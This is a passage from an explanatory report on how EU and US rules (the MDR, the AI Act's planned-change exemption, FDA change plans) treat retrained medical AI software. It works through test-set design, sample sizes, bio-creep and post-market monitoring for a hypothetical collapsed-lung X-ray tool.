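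COCIR lists the main conditions. The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity and must have an appropriate quality management system. It must justify why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance. It must also publish a declaration about the device and give the national authority information on request. An EU hospital that developed its own imaging algorithms, as the Mayo Clinic has done in the United States, could retrain them under this exemption and decide for itself when to release each version.

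Retraining a product that the hospital has bought is harder. Under Article 16, anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. An exception covers adapting a device to an individual patient without changing its intended purpose. COCIR's example is a bionic eye adjusted to restore one person's sight. Retraining the collapsed-lung software would affect every patient whose X-ray it reads, so the exception would not apply.

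The hospital would then have to use the exemption in Article 5(5) and explain why the unmodified product is not good enough for its patients. Test results could support its case if local retraining made the model more accurate there, as it did in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. But the hospital would also have to show that no competing product worked well enough, and its staff would need access to the model's parameters, which a manufacturer may refuse to provide. If the manufacturer's method for local retraining has already been assessed, as in COCIR's sepsis example, the hospital doesn't need the exemption.

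Article 5(5) also gives a hospital more freedom to try continuous learning, because no notified body has to certify the device. The hospital would have to show that its model remained safe as it changed, and it could not pass the model on to a hospital run by another legal entity. The exemption is therefore useful for hospitals with their own engineers, but not for a developer who wants to sell the same software to many hospitals.

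## Using the EU's rules for changes planned in advance

Under the EU's current device law, the MDR, the developer of the hypothetical collapsed-lung software would probably have to send each retrained version back to its notified body. The AI Act could spare it that step by exempting changes that a manufacturer planned before certification, but the exemption will not apply to medical devices until 2028. The European Commission also wants to add change plans like the FDA's to the MDR, but the European Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments vote, still have to agree.

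### What the AI Act exempts

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one after any "substantial modification". This applies whether the manufacturer sells the changed system to new customers or only updates the copies that hospitals already use.

Under Article 43(4), however, a change is not a substantial modification if the manufacturer determined it by the time of the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires the manufacturer to describe in detail the planned changes to the system and its performance, and to explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant with the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight.

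The developer of the invented software could reuse much of the retraining entry from its American plan. The acceptance criteria would describe the expected performance. The technical measures could include a protected test set, a comparison with earlier versions and a way to restore the last version.

Read literally, the exception covers only systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A locked model that its developer retrains twice a year doesn't obviously qualify, because each version stops learning before release. But the developer can rely on the definition in Article 3(23), which limits substantial modifications to changes that the developer did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. Planned retraining therefore falls outside the definition, whether or not the model learns in use.

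This wording is hard to reconcile with the claim that the EU requires models to be trained only once. EU legislators wrote a rule specifically for models that keep learning, whereas in all six of the FDA's examples the manufacturer makes and tests the change. However, no medical device manufacturer can use the EU rule yet, and notified bodies are still reluctant to certify models that keep learning.

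### What the manufacturer has to show

MDCG (2025) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, another body of member-state representatives, interpret the exception in their joint guidance, *MDCG 2025-6*, which the European Commission announced on 19 June 2025. The two bodies want manufacturers to specify planned changes clearly, describe the device's expected initial performance, and explain how they will validate and manage changes after the device goes on sale.

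Three other answers in the guidance affect models that learn in use. The manufacturer has to consider the planned changes in its clinical evaluation, so evidence about the first version alone would probably not be enough. The manufacturer also has to build in operating limits that the system cannot override. After sale, it has to monitor the device and tell users and, where necessary, the notified body about updates.

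Sampling could be a problem for devices in classes IIa and IIb. According to the MDCG, the MDR's sampling rules also apply to assessments under the AI Act, so if the notified body has not sampled a product, nobody outside the company may have read its planned changes. Since the MDCG expects the notified body to have assessed the changes, a manufacturer with several products should ask it to review the change plan for each one, including those it has not sampled.

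Hospitals that make devices for their own use under Article 5(5) of the MDR don't need the exception. No notified body assesses these devices, so they are not high-risk under the AI Act. The MDCG and the AI Board intend to issue further guidance on them because of their possible risks.

### Whether the exemption also lifts the MDR's approval duty

Article 43(4) exempts planned changes only from the AI Act's own requirement for a new assessment. Section 4.10 of Annex IX to the MDR separately requires approval for changes that could affect a certified device, and it contains no exception for planned ones. Hogan Lovells therefore questions whether the exemption extends to medical devices. If it doesn't, it would make very little difference to the manufacturer of a class III device, because the notified body would still have to approve each change under the MDR.

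In their answer to question 30, the MDCG and the AI Board reach the opposite conclusion, that a planned change "should not be understood as a change to the certified medical device" under section 4.10. They advise manufacturers to include this rule in their procedures for managing changes.

Their reasoning is thin, and they offer no argument from the wording of the MDR. In the previous answer, they call substantial modification an "autonomous concept" of the AI Act, which makes it a weak basis for deciding what counts as a change under a different law. They also stress that the two laws apply at the same time, and a product normally has to comply with every law that covers it. Both points favour Hogan Lovells' doubts.

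COCIR's older argument, that changes within assessed limits are already part of the approved design, supports the conclusion better because it relies only on the MDR. Accepting the conclusion is also practical, because the same notified body checks compliance with both laws in a single procedure and would otherwise review the same change twice.

Even so, a manufacturer cannot force its notified body to follow the guidance, because it is not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law. Hogan Lovells welcomes the MDCG's reading but doubts that every notified body will adopt it, given the liability risk. A notified body that does adopt it is unlikely to face objections from its supervisor, since the national authorities that supervise notified bodies also sit on the MDCG. However, a court hearing an injured patient's claim could still reject the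 MDCG's reading.

The dispute matters less for most class IIa and IIb devices, which depend more on the contract with the notified body than on section 4.10. If the invented software is in one of these classes, its developer could ask for a clause stating that changes already assessed in the plan need no further approval. For a class III device, the developer should get the notified body's interpretation of section 4.10 in writing before relying on the exemption.

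### When manufacturers can use the exemption

The AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. *MDCG 2025-6* still lists the earlier date of 2 August 2027. An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the date but kept medical devices under the high-risk rules. The Council gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

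Manufacturers cannot rely on Article 43(4) until August 2028. Notified bodies do not have to assess medical devices against the AI Act before then, so there is no second assessment for the exemption to remove. If the developer of the invented software applied for certification in 2027, it would receive an ordinary MDR certificate. It could still describe its planned changes in the technical documentation and ask the notified body to accept them based on COCIR's reasoning.

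A description written in 2027 may not also count under the AI Act from August 2028. The changes must have been part of the "initial conformity assessment", and a notified body that checked the device only under the MDR would not have considered the Act's requirements. It is safer to submit the planned changes again when the notified body first assesses the device under the Act.

The range of changes a manufacturer can plan is also unsettled. Hogan Lovells expects the exemption to cover only gradual changes that do not substantially alter the device's function or purpose. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modifications, and the MDCG says that how they apply to medical devices will then need to be examined. Until then, each notified body has to decide how much detail is enough.

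### Older devices and the incentive to leave them alone

Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the high-risk rules take effect is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. For medical devices, the MDCG set the cutoff at 2 August 2027, when those rules were due to start. By the same logic, the cutoff is now 2 August 2028.

Suppose 40 hospitals are using the invented software on that date. Those 40 copies stay outside the high-risk rules unless the developer later makes a significant design change, in which case it has to meet the Act's requirements, including those on data governance, logging and human oversight. A developer whose model was losing accuracy through drift would therefore have a financial reason to postpone the repair. The MDR's rule on legacy devices has a similar effect.

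Not every retrained version would have this effect. Recital 177, in the AI Act's explanatory introduction, says that a significant change here means essentially the same as a substantial modification. If the developer retrained the model on the same kind of X-rays and it still met the Act's requirements, the change might not count as one. But the developer would first have to know whether the older model met those requirements, and finding out could take much of the work it had hoped to avoid.

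The rule could also lead manufacturers to release changes earlier. According to the MDCG, a design change made before the dividing line does not trigger the high-risk rules, however large it is. A manufacturer planning a major update for autumn 2028 could therefore save work by releasing it in July. That might leave less time for testing, which would work against the rule's aim of making AI safer.

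The strength of these incentives depends on what counts as an older device. The MDCG applies the general principle of EU product law that each individual copy goes on the market separately. On this reading, a hospital that bought the invented software in September 2028 would need a copy that complied with the Act, even if the developer had not changed the design since 2027. A company still selling its product would soon have to comply even if it left the model alone, so leaving it alone would have the most benefit for products that companies still support but no longer sell.

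If the date of the first sale protected every later copy of the same model, the incentive would be much stronger. The MDCG wrote its answer before the Digital Omnibus, and the amended law takes precedence over the guidance. A manufacturer should therefore take legal advice before planning its sales around this point.

### The change plans proposed for the MDR

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the MDR and IVDR (COM(2025) 1023). It would require notified bodies to sort changes into three groups: changes that manufacturers could make without telling the notified body in advance, changes that they would have to report first but could make without approval, and changes that would still need approval.

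The Commission's summary of the proposal then introduces change plans: "Where appropriate, notified body and manufacturer shall agree on a predetermined change control plan." The plans could cover changes to the device or to the manufacturer's quality management system. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, manufacturers could then make the agreed changes without seeking new approval. People have long discussed such plans for AI, but the proposal would make them available for other devices too.

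For the invented software, a new font would probably belong in the first group and extending its use to children in the third. Retraining suits a plan because it is repeated and predictable. A Commission official, Alkhayat, told RAPS that the Commission had included the plans to make it easier to change software, including AI.

The reform would settle the dispute over section 4.10 more securely than *MDCG 2025-6* does, because the plans would have a basis in device law. Notified bodies accused of failing to assess a planned change could point to the MDR instead of relying on non-binding guidance about how another law affects the MDR.

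Because of the words "where appropriate", a notified body could still refuse, and the 51 bodies designated under the MDR could differ in what they accept. The Commission proposes that the national authority responsible for a notified body act as an ombudsperson in disputes between that body and manufacturers. *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a Council of the European Union progress report dated 5 June, records that some governments described the proposed dispute procedure as challenging.

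The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) contain two other measures that could help. Notified bodies would need documented procedures for talking to manufacturers before and after an application. A developer could use these talks to discuss a draft plan, much as American developers use the FDA's Q-Submission Program. Notified bodies could also join a recognised guarantee fund to cover their liability. This might make some of them less cautious, although the fund would not reduce the number of claims.

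The proposal would do less for continuously learning models. The Commission would replace section 17.4 of Annex I, on hardware and IT security, but leave the repeatability requirement for software in section 17.1 unchanged. The manufacturer would still have to explain how a model's results were repeatable while its parameters kept changing.

### Moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act

The same proposal would change how the AI Act applies to medical devices. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The MDR and IVDR are in Section A, so high-risk medical devices have to meet the Act's requirements directly, in addition to those of device law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the product law.

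The European Commission wants to move the MDR and IVDR to Section B. Article 43(4) would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, and manufacturers would depend on the change plans proposed for the MDR. Article 111(2) would also stop applying directly, which would remove the incentive to leave older models unchanged. If legislators made the move but dropped the change plans, manufacturers would lose the only explicit rule on planned changes now in EU law.

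Parliament had already voted for the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. But the final version of the Digital Omnibus, adopted that summer, kept medical devices under the high-risk rules. The question is now part of the MDR reform.

In June, several governments supported limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, according to the Council of the European Union. They wanted to avoid overlaps and have a single set of rules. Some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements under device law. But governments questioned several of the Commission's other proposed powers to amend the rules, so they may not agree to give it wide discretion over AI.

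Parliament's public health committee has since adopted its position, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes the committee's text as largely retaining the Commission's proposal. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the text still includes both the change plans and the move to Section B. The full Parliament has yet to adopt its position and was aiming to vote in early 2027.

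Health ministers reached a political agreement on 8 December 2026, based on a compromise by Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026) reports that the agreed position includes plans to streamline the rules for devices that use AI, but it mentions neither Section B nor change plans. The agreement lets the Council negotiate with Parliament once Parliament has adopted its own position.

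### Arguments over the reform

MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, argues that regulators have learned from nearly nine years of experience with the MDR and IVDR where the system has structural faults and how to make it more efficient without making it less safe. It considers the five-year renewal of certificates an artificial bottleneck and prefers periodic reviews based on the device's risk. It argues for simpler change control on the same grounds. Under the present rules, a notified body may spend time on a routine retraining that it could have spent on a new or riskier product.

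Germany's TÜV-Verband represents testing companies, some of which work as notified bodies. In *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the day of the Council's agreement, it welcomed progress on the reform but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements would leave safety gaps. It proposes rewarding manufacturers with less testing and lower costs if they can demonstrate high quality and safety, rather than lowering testing requirements for everyone.

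Both associations have a commercial interest, since manufacturers pay for assessments and testing companies earn money from them. But the TÜV-Verband's concern about fewer checks is well founded. The European Commission would put some software in a lower risk class and let notified bodies examine one representative device for a manufacturer's entire portfolio in classes IIa and IIb. If there were no safety concerns, notified bodies would audit manufacturers every two years instead of every year. Several governments were also wary of the combined effect of such simplifications, according to the Council of the European Union.

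These measures matter more for a model that changes under a plan. A notified body that accepts a plan is approving versions that do not yet exist, so it relies on later audits to find out whether the manufacturer ran the agreed tests. With two years between audits, the invented software could go through four retrained versions that no outsider had examined. A sensible compromise would be to require the manufacturer to send the notified body a short test report with each version, but let it release the version without waiting for a reply.

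The MDCG and the AI Board acknowledge that the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, which is the best evidence for the critics on AI requirements. The AI Act, for example, requires manufacturers to look for bias in their data, particularly where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, the feedback problem that Balcarcel and colleagues describe in intensive care. If medical devices move to Section B, that duty would no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission would have to write an equivalent into device law.

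Supporters of the move can reply that a careful notified body would ask about such risks anyway, because the MDR already requires manufacturers to manage the risks of their devices. But the Digital Omnibus weakens the case for moving, since it lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law. The choice depends partly on which problem is easier to fix. Keeping devices in Section A may duplicate some work, while moving them could leave a period without explicit AI rules if the Commission is slow to write new ones.

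If Parliament votes in early 2027, the two institutions will still have to negotiate, with about 18 months left before the high-risk rules start. Manufacturers may have to prepare for requirements that the reform then removes. Gilbert, a commentator quoted by Medical Device Network, welcomed the shift but expected a "disorderly transition" before its benefits appeared. If a notified body assesses a plan under Article 43(4) in autumn 2028, the plan could lose its legal basis soon afterwards unless the final reform text carries it over.

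### International guidance

Some of the missing detail may come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which regulators including the FDA and the European Commission try to align their rules. In June 2025, the MDCG reported that the forum was working on guidance for change plans and expected it to serve as a basis for future EU guidance. The forum finalised the guidance in August 2026. It is not legally binding in itself, so notified bodies have to follow it only if EU law or their own procedures require it.

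Hogan Lovells advises manufacturers to follow the forum's approach until the EU has more specific guidelines. The manufacturer should describe the planned changes and explain how new data will lead to them, how it will keep evaluating performance, and how it will control the risks of learning. These elements closely match the FDA's three-part plan.

The European Commission also wants to write cooperation with the forum into the MDR. This would make European plans more likely to eventually resemble American ones, but a notified body would not have to accept a plan just because the FDA had authorised it.

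### How the European and American plans compare

The table compares the FDA's plan with the AI Act's exemption and the plan proposed for the MDR.

| Feature | FDA change plan | AI Act, Article 43(4) | Proposed MDR plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to device manufacturers | Now | From 2 August 2028, unless the reform moves devices to Section B | Only if Parliament and the Council adopt it |
| Products covered | Devices with or without AI | High-risk AI systems that continue to learn; retrained models may rely on Article 3(23) | Devices with or without AI |
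| Who accepts the plan | FDA staff | The notified body, during conformity assessment | The notified body, by agreement with the manufacturer |
| Contents | Description of changes, modification protocol and impact assessment | Detailed description of changes and of the measures that maintain compliance | No list of contents in the Commission's summary |
| Change of intended use | Not allowed | No express ban, but Hogan Lovells expects the exemption not to cover it | Not addressed in the Commission's summary |
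| Adding a plan after launch | Possible through a new application | Unclear, because the changes must be part of the initial assessment | Not addressed in the Commission's summary |
| Effect on later changes | No new application for changes within the plan | No new assessment under the AI Act; the effect on MDR approval is disputed | No fresh approval for changes within the plan |

The largest practical difference today is that developers can use only the American plan. The FDA has also published detailed advice on what to include, and developers can study the public summaries of authorised plans, though many are incomplete. A developer preparing for the European exemption has a short legal text, about a page of non-binding guidance and no precedents.

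The systems also divide authority differently. In the United States, one agency writes the guidance and reviews the plans, so companies with similar products at least deal with the same organisation. In the EU, one notified body might accept a planned retraining that another would want to approve each time. A manufacturer has some influence because it can choose its notified body before applying, but changing to a more flexible one later could take considerable time and money.

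The same technical plan for the invented software could be a starting point under all three sets of rules. Retraining twice a year would again be the easiest change to include, and support for a third make of X-ray machine could also qualify.

The extension to children would probably need a separate assessment in both markets. Article 43(4) does not expressly forbid a planned change of purpose, so the developer could try to include the extension, but a notified body, like the FDA, would have little reason to accept it before seeing results from children.

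## Testing each new version and monitoring it in use

A developer needs test data to show that each new version of its model is good enough, whether it updates the model under an American change plan or sends each version to a notified body. According to the common claim about the two markets, the EU also requires the developer to use the same test data for each version.

### What the law requires of test data

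Article 3(32) of the AI Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market. The definition does not require the developer to use the same data for every version, so the test images can change. The neighbouring definition of a validation data set, the Act's name for tuning data, allows "a fixed or variable split". The MDCG explains that the Act also requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they have defined beforehand.

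The MDR already requires clinical data that are robust, reliable and representative of the device's intended use. The MDCG wants the test data to cover the relevant characteristics of the patients and of the places where clinicians use the device, and to help manage drift. A test set that never changed would eventually stop meeting these expectations. The European Commission and the European standards bodies are still working on more detailed rules for data.

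The FDA takes a similar position. Its guidance on change plans allows manufacturers to reuse a test set if they protect it from their developers. But the FDA also asks manufacturers how they will keep their data relevant as equipment, patients and clinical practice change, and when they will remove obsolete data.

EU law does not require developers to keep a fixed test set, but a notified body could ask for one in a particular case, and a developer might have good reasons to keep one.

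### Keeping a test set or replacing it

A fixed test set is useful mainly because it makes versions comparable. If the invented collapsed-lung software finds 184 of 200 cases in one year and 180 of a different 200 the next, the model may have become worse or the second group may have been harder. If both versions read the same 200 X-rays, the difficulty of the cases can't explain the difference.

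But the set gets older, and X-rays from 2026 can't show how well a version works on a machine that hospitals buy in 2029. Reusing the set also makes the results too optimistic. Suppose the developer builds ten candidate models that are equally good, tests them all on the 200 positive cases and releases the one with the highest score. If each pair of candidates disagrees on 4% of those cases, the released version will on average appear about 1.5 percentage points more sensitive than it really is, which is most of the 2-point loss the developer's American plan allows.

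The FDA research page *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly modified five kinds of machine-learning model and tested them on the same fairly small data set. The measured AUC rose well above the models' true performance. Thresholdout, a method that limits what developers learn from each test, reduced this overestimate. It reports a result from the test set only when that result differs clearly from the training result, and it adds random noise. The noise makes every estimate less certain, so the developer needs more cases to reach a firm conclusion.

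One simpler remedy is for an outside organisation to hold the images and tell the developer only whether a version has passed, though the developer would then struggle to find out why a version failed. Another is to collect a new test set each time, which avoids the problem altogether but requires radiologists to label the images. For the invented product, a reasonable compromise would be to keep one set of older X-rays for comparing versions over the years and to collect a second set of recent ones for each release. The release decision should depend mainly on the recent set, because those X-rays most resemble the ones the new version will read.

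### How many cases a comparison needs

The developer's plan allows a new version to lose at most two percentage points of sensitivity, a limit called the non-inferiority margin. Whether a test can detect a loss of that size depends on how many of its X-rays show a collapsed lung, because sensitivity is calculated only from those X-rays.

Suppose the old and new versions both have a true sensitivity of 90%. This is the plan's minimum, and it gives a slightly larger and therefore safer sample than the original version's 92%. The developer accepts a 2.5% risk of passing a version that is exactly two points worse (a one-sided alpha of 0.025). It also wants an 80% chance of passing a version that is just as good as the old one (80% power). In the standard formula, these two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

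n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ 0.02²

Here n is the number of positive cases and V measures how much chance affects the comparison. If the two versions read different X-rays, each version adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to V, for a total of 0.18. The formula then gives n = 3,528, so the developer needs about 3,500 positive cases for each version, or about 7,000 altogether.

If both versions read the same X-rays, they both find or both miss the collapsed lung in most cases, and only the cases on which they disagree affect the result. If they disagree on 4% of cases and neither is better overall, V is 0.04 and n is 784, so the developer needs about 780 positive cases in total, roughly a ninth as many as if each version read different X-rays.

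The same method gives the size of other tests the developer might want.

| What the developer wants to show | Positive cases needed |
|---|---|
| No more than 2 points worse, with separate X-rays | About 3,500 for each version |
| No more than 2 points worse, with shared X-rays and 4% disagreement | About 780 |
| The same, but with 8% disagreement | About 1,570 |
| No more than 1 point worse, with shared X-rays and 4% disagreement | About 3,140 |
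| Sensitivity above 90%, if the true figure is 92% | About 1,700 |

The original test set, with 200 positive cases, is far too small for any of these. Even if both versions were tested on the same X-rays, a new version just as good as the old one would have only about a 30% chance of passing. A margin five times as wide needs only one twenty-fifth as many cases, which helps explain why Imvaria, with a 10-point margin, could test Fibresolve on 83 patients with the disease.

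The 4% is an assumption, and the developer can estimate the real rate on its tuning data before deciding how many X-rays to collect. It should also allow for the specificity test, which the new version has to pass too. If each test had 80% power and the results were independent, a new version as good as the old one would pass both only 64% of the time. Raising the power of each test to 90% would increase this to 81% and require about 1,050 positive cases for the sensitivity test. The specificity test uses X-rays without a collapsed lung, which are easier to find.

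Collecting the cases also takes time. If each hospital confirms ten collapsed lungs a month, 13 hospitals would supply 780 cases in six months, just in time for the next update. Under the FDA's guidance, those 13 generally could not also supply training images. A developer with 40 customers could manage this, but one with ten would have to retrain less often, buy images elsewhere or accept a wider margin.

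The test also depends on accurate labels. The FDA asks whether the reference standard and the software tend to make the same mistakes. If the radiologists who label the test images miss the same small lung collapses as the software, those cases count as negatives and the measured sensitivity is too high. A CT scan taken soon after the X-ray would show whether the lung had collapsed in many of these cases, but most patients who have a chest X-ray don't have one. The agency also asks whether the main analysis will include every patient. For example, leaving out blurred X-rays that the software could not process would make the software look more reliable than it is.

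### Small losses that add up

Several updates can together seriously reduce the software's sensitivity even if each version passes a sound test. Suppose each update lowers true sensitivity by one percentage point, and the developer accepts any version within two points of the one before. Every update meets that standard, but after five updates sensitivity has fallen from 92% to 87%, and the software misses ten more cases in every 200.

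With 780 shared cases, a version that is one point worse has about a 29% chance of passing, so five such versions in a row would be unlikely to all pass. With 3,140 cases, the chance for each version rises to about 80%, because more cases make it easier to confirm that the loss is smaller than two points. If the developer carelessly ignored uncertainty and checked only that the measured difference was under two points, a one-point loss would pass about 92% of the time even with 780 cases, and five in a row would all pass about two-thirds of the time.

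One remedy is to tighten the margin. To keep the total loss over five updates to two points, the developer would have to limit each one to 0.4 points, which would take about 19,600 positive cases per test. The FDA recommends also comparing each version with the original, which takes far fewer cases. The third update in this example would be three points below the original and would almost certainly fail. Later comparisons will probably need somewhat more cases, because later versions are likely to disagree with the original more often. The plan still needs its fixed minimums in case of drift.

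### Bad updates that pass by chance

Even a clearly unacceptable version can pass testing by chance. Suppose the developer tests each version on fresh X-rays and accepts a 5% risk of passing a bad one. If it proposes six unacceptable updates in a row, the chance that the tests stop all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, which leaves about a 26% chance that at least one passes.

Six bad proposals in three years would be unusual, but a developer that keeps adjusting and retesting a failed model could easily make six attempts at a single release.

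The usual correction divides the permitted risk among the tests. With six tests at 0.83% each, the overall risk is at most 5%. Under the earlier assumptions, each test would then need about 1,050 positive cases instead of about 620, and the developer would have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

### Rules for approving a series of updates

The biostatistician Jean Feng has worked on testing and monitoring together. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon responded to that year's FDA discussion paper, which did not specify how to decide whether a change was good enough. They borrowed the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, where a series of new drugs, each shown to be not much worse than the last, can end with one considerably worse than the first.

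They accept an update only if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. This is stricter than the plan for the invented software, which would allow a version that was no better on anything. They justify the rule by pointing out that companies have sometimes changed products for commercial reasons, such as making comparison harder for competitors or selling a supposedly improved product.

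The researchers then simulated a manufacturer that proposes a series of models, and compared several approval rules. Under one simple rule, each new model only has to be acceptable compared with the version in use, and under another, only compared with the original. The researchers' own first rule requires it to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Testing starts with the oldest version and stops at the first failure, so the extra comparisons don't increase the risk of a wrong approval.

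That rule also has an error budget, which limits the expected number of bad approvals. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps, which would be seven and a half years for a product updated twice a year. Each test uses up part of the budget, and the manufacturer gets that part back when the test drops out of the window. Without a limited window, the budget would eventually run out and the manufacturer could no longer get anything approved. A second rule gives more leeway to manufacturers that prove real improvements, but allows an occasional bad approval.

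In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one model to the next. Each step looked like a reasonable trade because the margin was 5 points, but every two steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Under the rule that compared each model only with the version in use, both measures ended significantly below where they started. Both new rules limited the decline.

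Comparing models only with the original has a different weakness. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved. By then the original was a low standard, so the rule approved versions that undid earlier gains and performed about as badly as approving everything. The rule that compared models only with the version in use had the best average performance in this simulation, because its tests were less strict. Feng and colleagues conclude that bio-creep is a major concern and that their rules limit it without blocking many useful updates.

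For the invented product, the two simulations support the FDA's advice to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. If the developer kept all the versions in between, comparing the new one with those too would add little work, since the developer could run them all on the same X-rays.

The main limitation is that the patients in these simulations stayed the same, whereas drift is one of the main reasons for retraining. The guarantees weaken when drift changes which of two models is better, and Feng and colleagues advise against using their rules if that happens often.

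### Approving updates while patients change

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method for deciding which updates to approve when data drift over time. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to approving everything, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. The software may also decline to answer, which incurs a fixed penalty. If the drift is not too abrupt, the average error stays below that penalty plus a margin.

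In simulations with 50 steps and 75 labelled patients per step, a version of the method with 12 strategies matched or beat the best single strategy in all four settings. Feng also tested the method on the records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients in Boston, from 2009 to 2019. Every three months, a simulated developer retrained a model that predicts death in hospital. The locked model's error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the ten years. The new method averaged about 0.08. Approving every update gave the lowest average, 0.075, but Feng considers that too risky in practice.

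This is evidence that the method can adapt safely on one data set where drift was slow. The hospital had randomly shifted the dates in the records within a year to protect patients' privacy, which probably hid some of the drift. In the simulations, the guarantee's margin was 60% of the penalty for giving no answer, so the guarantee alone would have allowed results considerably worse than switching the software off. The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole period, which for 50 steps at two updates a year would be 25 years, so it could allow six months of poor results.

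Both methods need correct labels for a representative sample of patients at every step. The second also combines several models and changes their weights as results arrive, so it would be hard to give the product a version number useful to a radiologist or a notified body.

Feng and FDA researchers later published a paper (2022) on testing successive modifications with the same test data. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops a theory for an AI system that evaluates one study after another while its way of deciding keeps changing. For each study, the system can reject a hypothesis, retain it or defer the decision, and the theory is meant to control the system's false positives throughout its life. The paper cites the FDA's guidance on change plans. But it is about systems that judge evidence, such as whether two drug products are equivalent, so a developer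 could not apply it directly to chest X-rays.

### Monitoring duties in the European Union

A test before release can't cover every hospital, so regulators in both markets also expect manufacturers to monitor a device after sale. The MDR requires every manufacturer to have a surveillance system that actively collects and analyses data on how its device performs, whether or not anyone has complained. The manufacturer must summarise the results in a report at least once a year for devices in classes IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa.

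Manufacturers also have to report serious incidents to the national authorities. They generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. For diagnostic software, reporting these increases may matter more than reporting single cases, since a worsening model usually causes many small errors before it causes a serious incident.

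The AI Act will add to these duties when its high-risk rules start to apply to devices in August 2028. According to the MDCG, the main change is that manufacturers will have to watch, where relevant, for interactions with other AI systems. For example, if a hospital installed a second program that also reordered the X-ray queue, the manufacturer of the collapsed-lung software would have to consider how the two affected each other. The software will have to record events automatically, and the manufacturer should be able to use those records to look for bias that earlier tests missed. Hospitals will also have to monitor how the system operates and inform the manufacturer where relevant.

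A manufacturer can include all this in its existing MDR surveillance plan. The Act required the Commission to publish a template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but the Commission later proposed dropping the prescribed format to give companies more flexibility.

### Monitoring duties in the United States

American rules for most devices depend more on someone noticing harm. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act quickly to prevent a serious public health risk. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days.

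These rules suit a broken pump better than a diagnostic model, whose sensitivity could fall by several percentage points without producing a report. The hypothetical software misses 8% of collapsed lungs even when it performs as its manufacturer promised, so a single missed case is not evidence of a malfunction. And if a radiologist finds the collapsed lung an hour later and the patient recovers, there is no injury to report.

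The FDA tries to close this gap for devices that have a change plan. It expects their manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they release updates. It asks how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events, link adverse events to particular versions, and notice a decline in performance for one group of patients. Devices that must carry a unique identifier need a new one for each new version, which should help a hospital tell which version it was using when something went wrong.

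For AI devices in general, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance suggests a performance monitoring plan describing how the manufacturer collects data in use, detects and responds to changes, and informs users. The draft, which is not yet final, is mainly addressed to manufacturers that rely on monitoring to control a risk. The agency's later consultation on real-world performance also covered obstacles to monitoring, possible incentives and the protection of patients' data, according to the law firm Fenwick's briefing *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. Hospitals hold most of the data that manufacturers need, so incentives may matter as much as legal duties.

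The EU currently requires more monitoring than the United States for a locked model without a change plan, which supports Lee and colleagues' point that the European framework is not purely static. Neither the FDA nor the EU specifies how large a loss of sensitivity should lead to action, so developers in both markets have to propose their own limits.

### How long a bad version can go unnoticed

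Suppose a new version of the collapsed-lung software has a true sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%. With the same error risks as before, the developer would need about 86 confirmed cases to detect the drop. A hospital with ten cases a month would take almost nine months to collect them, while forty such hospitals pooling their results would take about a week.

A fall from 90% to 88% is much harder to detect. Detecting it would take about 1,850 cases, or more than four and a half months with all 40 hospitals reporting every case. By then the developer would be about to release the next version. Monitoring in use can therefore catch large failures quickly, but it can't replace a careful comparison before release.

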